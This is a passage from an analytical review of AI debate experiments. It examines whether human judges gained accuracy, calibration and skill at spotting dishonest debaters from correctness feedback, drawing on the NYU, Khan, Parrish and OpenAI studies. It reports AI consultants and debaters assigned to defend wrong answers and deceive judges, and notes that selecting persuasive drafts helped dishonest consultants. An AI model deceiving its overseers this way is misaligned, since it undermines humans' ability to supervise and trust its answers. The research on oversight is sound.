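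These results show only how people judged the AI systems of 2023, which are far weaker than today's. Judges in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues read debates by a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and were far less accurate. But those judges had no training, and the debaters had no hidden text to quote from, so we can't tell from the lower accuracy whether newer debaters are harder to judge, or whether a week of feedback on easy questions would have helped.

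## Whether judges became more accurate

Neither of the two main studies reports whether its judges improved. Michael and colleagues give one accuracy figure for each kind of session, and Khan and colleagues give separate figures for each format and experiment. Neither team published a plot of accuracy against the number of debates a judge had already seen. Neither compared judges who received correctness feedback with judges who did not.

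The NYU team released its transcripts for training machine learning models, but no published reanalysis appears to use them to track how the judges changed. No one appears to have tested feedback in debate by randomly choosing which judges learn the correct answers, either. Michael and colleagues recommend that future work give judges "continuous feedback to improve their performance". They evidently expect feedback to help, but they did not measure its effect.

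### Why the published averages cannot replace a learning curve

Comparing accuracy across the different kinds of session does not show whether judges improved with feedback, because the task changed too. Judges were right in 84% of the human debates, which began in February 2023, and in about 77% of the consultancies and AI debates, which were added in June and July. Treating this difference as a trend would imply that judges became seven points less accurate after months of feedback.

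The change of task is a much more likely explanation. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), AI judges were right in 77% of debates and 68% of consultancies. Nobody trained these judges on the debaters' transcripts, so practice cannot explain the difference. Accuracy was 75% when the judge read a case for each answer but the two sides could not reply to each other. Most of the advantage therefore came from seeing both cases, which a consultancy does not allow.

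In the same experiments, the AI judge became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled, although the judge itself had learned nothing from their debates. Better debating, rather than anything the judges learned, could likewise explain any rise in accuracy at NYU.

Changes in who was judging could also produce a false trend. Participants joined at different times, and some worked much faster than others. Suppose half the judges are right 75% of the time and judge four debates each, while the other half are right 90% of the time and judge twelve. Average accuracy will be 82.5% over the first four debates and 90% from the fifth on, even if nobody improves. To avoid this, an analyst would have to compare each judge's later accuracy with their own earlier accuracy.

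Differences in difficulty between questions may be a smaller problem. If some questions had been reliably easy and others reliably hard, verdicts on the same question would have agreed more often than verdicts in general. Michael and colleagues found little sign of this, but their check is weak because the human debates averaged only about one and a half per question.

One result from their statistical model could reflect learning. Judges differed far more from one another in AI consultancies than in any other kind of session. Based on the published values, a judge one standard deviation below average would be about 52% accurate, and a judge one standard deviation above would be about 97% accurate. Some judges may have worked out how to question GPT-4 while others had not. But there were only about four AI consultancies per participant, so the estimate is very uncertain, and the model cannot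 distinguish people who learned quickly from people who were good at the task from the start.

### Which way the order of sessions biases the comparison

The late start of consultancies also affects the ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy. The gap understates the advantage of debate if practice at judging carries over from debate to consultancy, because judges had more practice before they reached consultancy. But if skill is specific to a format, the gap may overstate that advantage, because it compares practiced debate judges with people new to consultancy.

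A rough calculation shows how the two effects compare. The study had about eight human debates and five human consultancies per participant. Suppose a judge finished all eight debates before her first consultancy. At her average debate, she had 3.5 earlier sessions behind her, all of them debates. At her average consultancy, she had ten earlier sessions behind her, but only two of them were consultancies. Let a be the gain in accuracy from each earlier session of any kind, and b the extra gain when the earlier session was in the same format. The order of sessions then changes the measured advantage of debate by

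a(3.5 − 10) + b(3.5 − 2) = −6.5a + 1.5b

If each earlier session raises a judge's accuracy by half a percentage point regardless of format, the measured gap is about three points too small, and debate's advantage with equally practiced judges would be about 13 points. The measured gap is too large only if a session in the same format helps more than about four times as much as a session in the other format. Even then, the error would probably be small. For example, if each session in the same format added a full point and sessions in the other format added nothing, the gap would be 1.5 points too large.

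The real schedule was less simple than this. In their group reviews, participants shared advice for judging consultancies, such as asking about parts of the story that the consultant had not covered. This would have raised accuracy in consultancy and made debate's advantage look even smaller. But by June, some consultants had spent months defending wrong answers against an opponent, and now they could do it without one. They also got advice from the reviews, such as to seem cooperative when a judge became suspicious. Better deception would have lowered accuracy in consultancy and made debate look better than it was. The order probably makes the measured gap too small, but the direction of the error depends on how quickly judges and consultants learned, which nobody measured.

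A second conclusion has the same problem. Michael and colleagues suggest that debate works better with more skilled debaters, because judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 78% of debates between copies of GPT-4. The AI debates came last, so any general benefit from practice would have raised the 78% and made the difference look smaller than it was. The difference is also not statistically significant.

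### How many judgments a test would need

Suppose judges were right 80% of the time in the first half of a study and 88% in the second, which averages out to the 84% observed at NYU. Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning that if the rise is real, they have four chances in five of getting a statistically significant result. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of judgments needed in each half is

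n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.88 × 0.12) / (0.88 − 0.80)² ≈ 325

The value 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the desired power. The middle term reflects how much individual verdicts vary by chance. The last term is the square of the rise to be detected, so detecting a rise half as large would take roughly four times as many judgments.

The study would need about 650 human debates, but it had 154. With 77 in each half, it would have only about a 27% chance of detecting the rise. The estimated change would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so if the data showed a rise of eight points, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of four points to a rise of 20. For an 80% chance of detection, judges' accuracy would have to rise by about 16 points, from 76% to 92%, which is almost the estimated ceiling of 92.5%.

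If improvement was steady, a model that used the position of every debate, instead of just splitting them into halves, would need about a quarter fewer judgments, but that is still about 490. Adding the other 259 NYU sessions would not help much, since consultancies and AI debaters came late and a change in skill would be hard to separate from a change in format. Collecting more data would have been slow. The team's 413 sessions took seven months, and at that pace 650 would take about eleven.

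So if someone reanalyzed the NYU transcripts and found no significant improvement, that would be very weak evidence that judges hadn't improved. They could have improved by a useful amount without the data showing it.

Khan and colleagues collected more judgments. In their training week, 30 recruits answered 24 questions each and saw the correct answer every time, which gave 720 judgments. Comparing the two halves of the week, with 360 judgments in each, could detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 88% if the questions were equally hard throughout and the formats evenly mixed. Part of any rise might still come from recruits getting used to the software and the rules.

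Khan and colleagues' main test was even larger, with 953 verdicts, and each judge saw the questions in random order. A comparison of early and late verdicts across all formats would have had a better than 90% chance of detecting a rise of this size. But judges received no feedback during the test, so the comparison would measure the effect of practice alone. Khan and colleagues also pooled the main test with their smaller experiments, which makes the averages more precise but loses the order of the verdicts, which is needed to plot a learning curve.

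### What other human experiments add

Parrish and colleagues' earlier experiment with short written debates comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. In the main task, judges saw their bonus after each question so that they could learn to adjust their confidence. A right answer earned money and a wrong one lost it, so judges could also tell from their bonus which answer was correct. Judges who abstained received a fixed amount, so they did not learn the correct answer. The team also sent judges their overall accuracy between rounds.

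Partway through, the team changed the bonuses so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, up from 60%. Accuracy on the questions that judges chose to answer after reading both rounds of arguments rose from 77.7% to 82.9%. Judges also abstained much more often, on 22.0% of questions instead of 7.1%, so the increase in accuracy may not be the result of feedback.

In the published figures, correct answers fell by 7.5 percentage points as a share of all questions and incorrect answers by 7.4, so the answers that judges stopped giving were about as accurate as coin tosses. Judges could have produced the entire increase by declining to guess, without getting better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The team's own analysis, which left out abstentions, found no significant change in accuracy.

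Carro and colleagues reported in October 2026 that judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Of the 92 judges, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. The rise was not due to practice, because each person judged only one debate and was never told the correct answer during the procedure.

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a small project in which five experienced debate judges with no programming background had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. All five had worked on the experiments by Khan and colleagues, so they had probably completed the week of training with feedback. They were right in eight of ten debates in each of two pilots. The post does not mention any feedback on correctness during the pilots.

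These scores are too few to reveal a trend. With 16 correct verdicts out of 20, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The second pilot also used harder questions and a different AI model. With so few questions, a single misleading question can strongly affect the score. In the first pilot, both wrong verdicts were on the same question, about code that seems to convert the number 8 to base 3. The correct conversion is 22, but the code subtracts where it should divide, so it returns 222.

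*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the physics debates that OpenAI ran in late 2019. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The debates did not work reliably, even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them. The debate rules do not include a step for telling the judge the correct answer. The team also revised the rules whenever it found a way for the dishonest debater to win, so a rising success rate could have been due to better rules, better judges or both.

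OpenAI dealt with poor judging by choosing different judges. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* that workers recruited online often seemed inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team introduced a screening test that accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition excluded people who might know enough physics not to need the debate.

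| Study | Correctness feedback | Debates per judge | Accuracy in debate | Main obstacle to measuring learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | After every debate | About 8 between humans | 84% | Participants and debating skill changed over time |
| Khan and colleagues, main test | Only in earlier training, on easy questions | About 23 | 88% | No feedback during the test |
| Parrish and colleagues | Bonus shown after each question | Repeated judging | 77.7%, then 82.9% of answered questions | New bonuses led judges to abstain more |
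| Barnes and colleagues | No step for it in the rules | Varied | Short of the 90% target | Rules kept changing |
| *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* | None mentioned | 2 in each pilot | 80% in both pilots | Only 20 debates; questions and AI model changed |
| Carro and colleagues | None in the procedure | 1 | 57.6%, up from 41.3% before the debate | Nobody judged a second debate |

The accuracy figures in the table are not directly comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty and in how much the judge can see. For example, the 88% in the second row is not evidence that a week of feedback works better than feedback after every debate.

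### Why right-or-wrong feedback often teaches slowly

Psychologists also call performance feedback "outcome feedback", since it only shows whether a judgment was right. They contrast it with cognitive feedback, which describes how the available clues relate to the truth and to the person's own judgments. In the Dobbs example, the judge might learn from cognitive feedback that debaters who don't answer a direct question are usually defending the wrong answer, and that she has often sided with them anyway.

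Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor (1989) reviewed research on this distinction in *Effects of Cognitive Feedback on Performance*. They concluded that the part of cognitive feedback that improved people's judgments seemed to be information about the task, meaning how the clues relate to the truth. Outcome feedback had often helped little when the clues were unreliable. Most of this research used a few clearly defined clues, but a debate judge has to decide what counts as a clue, which probably makes learning from outcomes even harder.

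One reason is that the correct answer to a two-choice question carries very little information. It is worth at most one bit, the amount in the result of a fair coin toss, and less if the judge already expected it. For a well-calibrated judge who is 84% sure, the average is

0.84 × log₂(1/0.84) + 0.16 × log₂(1/0.16) ≈ 0.63 bits

At that rate, eight debates provide about five bits of information. The numerical score that NYU judges received adds no information, because a judge can calculate it from her own credence and the correct answer. The score may make a confident mistake more memorable, but she cannot learn from it why she made the mistake.

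Five bits is little information when she could change many habits. Suppose she is right in 75% of the debates she ends after one round and 88% of those she continues. By the formula used earlier, a researcher would need about 136 debates of each kind to detect the difference reliably. A judge can act on weaker evidence than a researcher would need for publication, but even to have an 80% chance of seeing the better habit come out ahead, she would have to keep count of her results over about 12 debates of each kind. That makes 24 debates, three times the average participant's eight human debates.

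Luck makes this worse, because feedback on the first few debates can seem to confirm a worthless rule. If tone has no connection with the truth, a judge who always believes the debater with the more confident tone will be right half of the time overall, but she has nearly a one in three chance of being right in at least three of her first four debates.

Brehmer (1980) argued in *In One Word: Not from Experience* that people are poorly equipped to learn from experience when the signs they rely on are only probabilistically related to the outcome. They tend to look for rules that always work, and they pay more attention to cases that support a rule than to cases that could refute it. Since every rule eventually fails in this setting, people may go from one rule to another without recognizing that an imperfect one was the best available. Debate judges face this problem because almost any sign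 of dishonesty will sometimes appear in an honest debater.

Feedback on the outcome also leaves the judge to guess which clue misled her. After a pilot round, Parrish and colleagues asked their judges how they had decided. Many had looked for logical inconsistencies or relied on the quoted text, but several had favored the answer with more detail, which the researchers considered potentially misleading. A judge who combined these clues could not tell from a wrong result which one to trust less. This was even harder for the pilot judges, because they learned their results only several days after finishing.

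Experience can still be useful. Kahneman and Klein (2009) argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that people develop reliable intuitions under two conditions: the environment must contain stable regularities, and people must have enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess meets both conditions. Poker does too, even though luck decides many hands, because good play still wins more often over a long series of games.

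The NYU debates gave judges prompt and mostly clear feedback, but little practice. The average participant judged about 22 sessions spread over four kinds of task, while poker players can play thousands of hands. It is also uncertain how much one debate resembles the next. Some lessons, such as waiting for a reply before deciding, should hold for almost any story, but others depend on how a particular debater argues.

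Group reviews at NYU were closer to cognitive feedback than simply telling judges whether their verdicts were right. When the group discussed a story, participants who had read it could point out the passage that would have changed the judge's mind. If NYU judges improved at consultancies or at judging GPT-4, these explanations may have helped them more than the correct answers did, but the judges received both, so the effects can't be separated.

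## Whether judges' confidence came to match their accuracy

Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities partly so that debate could "fail gracefully" when neither side can settle the question. A judge who can't follow the arguments can report a probability close to 50%, and nobody has to rely on the verdict. This works only if judges know when they are unsure. Correctness feedback should help, because it lets judges compare their confidence with their results.

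The two main studies do not clearly show that judges' confidence came to match their accuracy. The NYU judges learned the correct answer after every session, but they were overconfident when they felt most certain. The judges trained by Khan and colleagues completed a short calibration exercise, then worked for eleven weeks without feedback, and were underconfident in debates.

### Two ways to measure calibration

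Suppose a judge gives 20 verdicts, reporting 70% confidence in ten of them and 95% in the other ten. She is right 80% of the time in each group, so she is underconfident by 10 percentage points in the first and overconfident by 15 in the second.

To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts:

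(10/20) × |0.70 − 0.80| + (10/20) × |0.95 − 0.80| = 0.125

A perfectly calibrated judge would have an error of zero. The measure ignores direction, so underconfidence in one bin does not cancel overconfidence in another.

The Brier score compares each stated probability with the outcome, which counts as 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. It is the average of the squared differences:

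[8 × (1 − 0.70)² + 2 × (0 − 0.70)² + 8 × (1 − 0.95)² + 2 × (0 − 0.95)²] / 20 ≈ 0.176

Lower Brier scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% gets 0.25. If the judge in the example had said 80% every time, her calibration error would have fallen to zero, but her Brier score would have fallen only to 0.16. She would still have been as confident in her wrong verdicts as in her right ones. Psychologists call the ability to tell the two apart discrimination. The Brier score reflects calibration, discrimination and accuracy together, so it can improve just because a judge is right more often.

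### Overconfidence near certainty at NYU

Michael and colleagues published the calibration errors in the table below. The other two columns are calculated from their figures for average score, length and accuracy. These calculations remove the NYU score's deduction for length, which leaves the average logarithm of the judge's credence in the correct answer.

| Condition | Expected calibration error | Average score without the length deduction | Score if judges had always reported their average accuracy |
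|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 0.11 | −0.81 | −0.63 |
| Human consultancy | 0.17 | −1.09 | −0.83 |
| AI debate | 0.16 | −1.06 | −0.76 |
| AI consultancy | 0.17 | −1.00 | −0.72 |

Judges were best calibrated in human debate, although differences in the number of sessions may explain a little of this. Chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy, and these tend to be larger in smaller samples. Even perfectly calibrated judges who spread their verdicts evenly over five confidence bins from 50% to 100% would have an expected error of about 0.06 for the 154 human debates and 0.08 for the 76 AI consultancies.

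To get more data for each level of confidence, the team also plotted the credences judges gave both during and at the end of sessions. Between 90% and 100%, judges were overconfident in all four conditions. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in human debate and overconfident in human consultancy. AI debate had the smallest calibration error on this measure, apparently because judges often stayed between 50% and 60%, where they were better calibrated. A judge who learns nothing and reports a credence near 50% can be well calibrated but is not much use as a supervisor.

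The underconfidence below 90% may not be a real failing. Only the final credence affected the score, so a judge lost nothing by reporting 60% in the middle of a debate when she was more confident than that. She may even have kept the number low so that both debaters, who could see it, would keep working.

Final verdicts are better evidence of overconfidence. When judges in human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time, only slightly above their 84% accuracy across all human debates. Faulty questions may explain part of the shortfall. If the accuracy ceiling really is about 92.5%, even a judge who understood every story perfectly should rarely have reported 99%, but the judges' 88% is below that ceiling too.

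Poorly placed confidence lowered the judges' scores in the table. In human debates, they averaged −0.81, but they would have averaged −0.63 if they had picked the same answers and reported 84% confidence every time. They could not have known in advance to use 84%, but the comparison shows that varying their confidence from debate to debate lowered their average score. The same was true in the other three conditions. A few confident mistakes can do this, since one wrong verdict at 99% loses 6.64 points, as much as 36 correct verdicts at 88%.

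With the length deduction included, the average score was below −1 in every condition except human debate. Michael and colleagues point out that the average judge in the other conditions would have scored better by stopping at the start with their confidence at 50%.

### Why feedback after every session may not cure overconfidence

The published figures combine sessions from all seven months, so they cannot show whether judges became less overconfident with experience. But there are reasons to expect their overconfidence would shrink slowly.

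Consider a judge who reports 99% confidence and is right 88% of the time. Her average score per debate, before the length deduction, is

0.88 × log₂(0.99) + 0.12 × log₂(0.01) ≈ −0.81

If she reported 88% instead, it would be

0.88 × log₂(0.88) + 0.12 × log₂(0.12) ≈ −0.53

Over many debates, her overconfidence lowers her score by an average of 0.28 points per debate. But the average NYU participant judged only about eight human debates, and this judge has a 0.88⁸ ≈ 36% chance of getting eight in a row right. If she does, she scores −0.01 per debate, while a colleague who reports 88% and is also right every time scores −0.18. The overconfident judge then ranks higher on the leaderboard, and all her feedback suggests that her confidence was justified.

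Few judges would be 99% confident in every debate. If she reports 99% in only four of the eight, she has a 60% chance of being right in all four. She would need to report 99% in 24 debates to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

A mistake strongly hints that a judge is overconfident, because someone who really was right 99% of the time would have only about an 8% chance of being wrong at least once in eight debates. But to learn from the mistake, the judge has to accept that her confidence was the problem. She might instead blame the honest debater for missing a quotation, or the question writer for marking the wrong answer, and in some of the NYU debates she would have been right to do so. The chart on her screen showed the penalty for a mistake but not her chance of making one.

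Participants in the NYU group reviews suggested that judges who were learning little from AI debaters should consider stopping with a low credence. This advice helps judges who know they are unsure, but not those who feel certain and are wrong.

### A misread score and a calibration game

Khan and colleagues scored recruits in their training week with a quadratic rule, which uses squared differences like the Brier score. It was a proper scoring rule, like the one at NYU, but it confused recruits, and many concluded that they should always report maximum confidence.

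Under a quadratic rule, the expected loss from misreporting is the square of the gap between belief and report. A recruit with an 88% chance of being right who reports 95% loses only (0.95 − 0.88)² ≈ 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a recruit with a 60% chance who makes the same report loses about 0.12. The training questions were easy, and maximum confidence earned the best score on every question that a recruit got right. A recruit who judged the rule by its results on 24 such questions could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it was best to always report maximum confidence.

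After the second week, the team removed the score and told judges to aim for well-calibrated confidence. Before the main experiments, every judge completed a calibration training game from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The game took one to two hours, and the team paid judges their normal hourly rate for it.

In the main test, judges were underconfident in both static and interactive debates. In static debate, they reported at least 75% confidence in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Since overall accuracy was 88%, the accuracy of the remaining verdicts must have been about

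(0.88 − 0.65 × 0.94) / 0.35 ≈ 77%

although the judges had not given any of them more than 70%. Their confidence was too low, but it was informative. Someone who acted only on the more confident verdicts would have halved the error rate, from 12% to 6%. Judges also had better Brier scores in debate than in consultancy.

The calibration game may not be the reason the judges weren't overconfident. Khan and colleagues did not report how well calibrated the judges were before they played it, and no group skipped it. Their study also differed from the NYU one in several ways that could have lowered confidence or changed how it appeared in the data.

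The most obvious difference is that the software did not accept confidence above 95%. A judge who was certain and always right would look underconfident by five points, and nobody could make the mistakes at 99% confidence that were so damaging at NYU. But the limit cannot explain why judges gave 70% or less to verdicts that were right about 77% of the time. Judges also had to report confidence in steps of five points and could not choose 50%, so a judge with no idea which side was right had to report at least 55% for one of them.

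Incentives and selection may have mattered too. The NYU judges competed on a leaderboard, while these judges no longer saw a score. The nine recruits the team had removed may also have been less well calibrated.

The debates probably don't explain the underconfidence, because GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident when the team measured its confidence as a judge of the same transcripts. The human judges' underconfidence also wasn't limited to the main test. The team got comparable results when it combined 3,315 verdicts from its first eight experiments. The judges' caution did not depend on continuing feedback.

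### Better confidence without correctness feedback

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports Brier scores from before and after each session, which neither main study does. Judges decided whether a claim about COVID-19 was true and rated their confidence, then went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o and answered again. The average Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

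The published procedure has no step that tells judges whether the claim was true, so the improvement seems to have come from hearing both sides rather than from correctness feedback. The NYU judges were also better calibrated in human debate than in human consultancy. Debate can produce that advantage without feedback, so the advantage is not evidence that the feedback worked.

With debate, a little over half of the improvement in Brier score came from better accuracy, and the rest came from confidence that fit the results better. A judge who is right with probability a, and always reports a, gets a Brier score of a(1 − a). Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, which would lower that score from 0.233 to 0.210. In consultancy, accuracy fell only slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, so nearly all of the worsening in the score came from misplaced confidence. By the end, judges would have scored much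 better by ignoring the consultant and saying 50% every time.

The comparison between the two formats has some weaknesses. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges may have been more likely to benefit from any discussion. The confidence scale, on which judges rated their confidence in their chosen answer from 0 to 100, is also a problem because some gave ratings below 40%. A judge who picks "true" and reports 30% probably means that she is unsure, not that "false" is more likely, so treating her rating as a probability makes her look badly calibrated.

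Judges in this experiment were overconfident even after debate, most of all when they reported more than 80% confidence. Hearing the other side reduced their overconfidence but, like the NYU feedback, did not remove it.

### What calibration training can achieve

Psychologists have studied calibration training more directly, usually with general-knowledge questions. Untrained people tend to be overconfident. According to *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, people answering moderately difficult questions are typically right only 75% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

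Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) distinguish two possible causes of overconfidence. People may feel more certain than they should, or they may have a reasonable feeling of certainty but attach the wrong number to it. The researchers thought the second might be the main problem, because people's answers are more often right when their confidence is higher, which shows that they have some sense of when they are right. If people only need to learn which number goes with which feeling, training might correct the problem.

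Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tested in two experiments whether training could bring people's confidence into line with their accuracy. In the first, participants made 200 probability assessments in each of 11 sessions and received comprehensive feedback after each session. They learned a considerable amount, almost all of it after the first round of feedback. The second experiment cut the training to three sessions and showed the same pattern. In a later report, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff write that 24 people took part across the two experiments and that each received feedback on their own calibration.

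This result is less encouraging for debate than it looks. One round of feedback produced most of the improvement, but that round covered 200 answers, about nine times the number of sessions the average NYU participant judged in seven months. The feedback also described participants' calibration over the whole set, so they did not have to work out the pattern from individual right and wrong answers. If someone gives 40 answers with high confidence and is right 88% of the time, the margin of error on her measured accuracy is about 10 points, enough to suggest that 99% confidence is too high. With four such answers, the margin is more than 30 points, which is too wide to suggest that.

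An individual debate judge may never produce enough verdicts for a useful summary, but a group can. Michael and colleagues at NYU could have told their judges that verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, and each judge could have adjusted her numbers. They do not mention doing this, although they recommend calibration training for judges in future work. Researchers could also convert the judges' reported 99% to 88% afterward, if they had enough debates with known answers to estimate the correction.

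Neither approach would help a judge tell her right verdicts from her wrong ones. Stone and Opel (2000), who used slides of artworks, treat calibration and discrimination as separate skills that need different training. Their "performance feedback" shows people how their confidence compares with their accuracy, and may include a graph and help in reading it. This is more than the right-or-wrong signal that debate judges received, and it is suited to correcting confidence that is too extreme. To improve their discrimination, people need "environmental feedback", which is information about the subject itself.

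A judge who says 99% and is right 88% of the time could learn from a graph to say 88%. She would still make the same mistakes, and nobody could tell from her confidence which verdicts to check. To do better, she would have to learn to tell debates that have settled the question from those that only seem to have. The NYU group reviews were closer to this kind of training than the scores were.

Feedback can also make calibration worse. Olsson and Juslin studied simple perceptual judgments. When participants judged one stimulus at a time, training with feedback made them more underconfident and less well calibrated. When they compared two stimuli, feedback had little or no effect. Weighing arguments is very different from a perceptual task, so these results are weak evidence about debate, but they are a reason not to assume that more feedback always brings confidence closer to accuracy.

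*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, cites some evidence that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US National Weather Service forecasters show little or no overconfidence. All of them get regular feedback on their judgments. But they also make the same kind of judgment repeatedly, and people who are bad at it may not stay in the job, so feedback may not be the only reason they are well calibrated.

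Political experts who forecast world events have often had no incentives for accuracy, little training or practice with probability scales, and no timely, clear feedback. Experiments suggest that supplying any of these can reduce overconfidence, although most experiments lasted at most a few laboratory sessions. Forecasting tournaments supply them for much longer, since forecasters give probabilities on many questions and are scored once the outcomes are known. NYU judges had similar scoring, practice and prompt results, but they made far fewer judgments than a regular tournament forecaster can.

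Whether calibration carries over to new tasks is less certain. People trained by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. Practice on several kinds of task may help people learn a more general lesson. The judges who played the Metaculus game had to apply what they learned to debates about science fiction stories, and nobody measured how much of it they kept. Judges who supervise AI systems would face an even bigger change, from practice questions to ones that nobody can check.

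## Whether judges learned to distrust all debaters

The published figures do not show that correctness feedback made judges suspicious of everyone. Judges at NYU learned the correct answer after every session and still believed human consultants too readily. They leaned slightly toward distrusting GPT-4 consultants, but GPT-4's weaker arguments could explain that even if the judges had not become more suspicious.

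A judge who has been fooled may learn to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones, or she may become more skeptical of every debater. Either way she will catch more lies, so counting them does not reveal which happened.

### Two ways to catch more lies

Signal detection theory separates these reactions. Sensitivity is how well a judge tells honest from dishonest arguments, regardless of how much she trusts debaters in general. Her response criterion is how much convincing she needs before she accepts a claim, and general distrust raises it.

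Suppose each consultant leaves the judge with some impression of truthfulness. Honest consultants leave a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The judge believes anyone whose impression exceeds her criterion. If H is the share of honest consultants she believes and F is the share of dishonest ones she believes, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is zero for a judge who cannot tell the groups apart. The criterion, c, is zero for a neutral judge, negative for a trusting one and positive for a distrustful one. The formulas assume that impressions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

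The table shows four invented judges who each hear equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants.

| Judge | Honest consultants believed | Dishonest consultants believed | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 67% |
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 69% |
| Distrustful | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Neutral and more sensitive | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% |

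If the trusting judge becomes distrustful, she believes 34 fewer of every hundred lies and 34 fewer of every hundred truths, and her accuracy stays at 67%. Only the last judge has become any better at telling honest consultants from dishonest ones.

### Too much trust in human consultants

Michael and colleagues report that dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, so judges were correct in 60% of those cases. Overall accuracy in human consultancy was 74%. With equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants, judges must have believed honest ones about 2 × 74 − 60 = 88% of the time. For GPT-4, published accuracy was 87% with dishonest consultants and 74% with honest ones. The researchers did not report sensitivity (d′) or a criterion (c), so those columns and the best-possible column below are calculated from their percentages.

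| Consultant | Honest believed | Dishonest believed | d′ | c | Actual accuracy | Accuracy with the best criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 88% | 40% | 1.43 | −0.46 | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 1.77 | 0.24 | 80% | 81% |

Judges were too trusting of human consultants. If half of the 96 sessions had an honest consultant, judges disbelieved about six honest consultants and believed about 19 dishonest ones, an imbalance too large to be explained by chance. Removing this bias would have raised their accuracy by only about two points. If they had been equally biased toward distrust (c = 0.46), they would have believed 12% of the dishonest consultants and only 60% of the honest ones, and would still have been right 74% of the time.

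These judges had few chances to learn to be suspicious from their mistakes. The average participant judged about five human consultancies, so a typical judge met two or three dishonest consultants and was fooled by one. Many had also debated for months before consultancies began. In those debates an opponent could expose a false claim, and judges may have kept the level of trust that made sense there.

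More suspicion would not have given judges the facts they lacked, either. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancy to the judge's failure to get key evidence from the story out of a dishonest consultant. These failures account for about 13 of the 19 lies that judges believed. In discussions afterward, judges agreed that human consultancies felt considerably harder than human debates, because they could not tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding part of the story.

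### Why the lean against GPT-4 is weak evidence of learning

With GPT-4, judges rejected truths more often than they believed lies. There are several reasons to doubt that months of feedback had taught them to distrust all debaters, although that would explain the pattern.

The apparent lean toward distrust may not be real. With the 76 AI consultancies split evenly, judges rejected about ten of the 38 honest consultants and believed about five of the 38 dishonest ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The contrast between GPT-4 and human consultants is much better supported, but the same judges showed both patterns during the same summer. General distrust should have appeared with the human consultants too.

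A change in c also doesn't have to come from the judge. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) point out in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* that c also changes when the evidence becomes more or less convincing, even if the criterion stays the same. A judge who kept the same criterion for both kinds of consultant would produce all the figures in the table if GPT-4's honest arguments were about half a standard deviation less convincing than people's, and its dishonest arguments about 0.9 standard deviations less convincing.

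GPT-4's arguments seem to have been less convincing. Of the text it quoted as a consultant, 26% repeated earlier quotations, compared with 2% for human consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that when GPT-4 lied badly, judges had strong evidence that it was defending the wrong answer, but when it was honest, they had no equally clear evidence and remained somewhat unsure. They also think GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it a poor liar. Judges may also have learned to recognize GPT-4's particular habits, which is different from learning to distrust all debaters.

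The other main study supports the same conclusion. After weeks without feedback, Khan and colleagues' judges trusted AI consultants too much. Consultancies in that study were also divided equally between right and wrong answers, and judges were wrong in 22% of them. At least 74% of those errors involved a consultant defending the wrong answer. Judges therefore believed at least a third of the dishonest consultants and rejected at most about 11% of the honest ones, which puts c at roughly −0.4 or lower.

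Feedback may not explain why the NYU judges leaned the other way, because the consultants were different as well. Khan and colleagues used a newer model and kept only its most persuasive drafts. When they tested this kind of selection with an AI judge, it helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. Better liars would make their judges look more trusting even if both groups of judges had the same criterion.

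### Why equal distrust cancels out in a debate

A debate judge who discounts both sides equally still picks the same answer, but her confidence may fall. If she treats all evidence as half as informative as before, a credence of 90% (odds of nine to one) drops to 75% (three to one). General distrust could therefore help explain why the judges in Khan and colleagues' main test were underconfident in debates, although nobody tested this.

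Signal detection theory also predicts how much a second argument should help. The difference between an honest and a dishonest impression averages d′, but it contains the random variation of both, which makes its standard deviation √2. If the two impressions are independent and the judge picks the stronger one, her accuracy is

Φ(d′ / √2)

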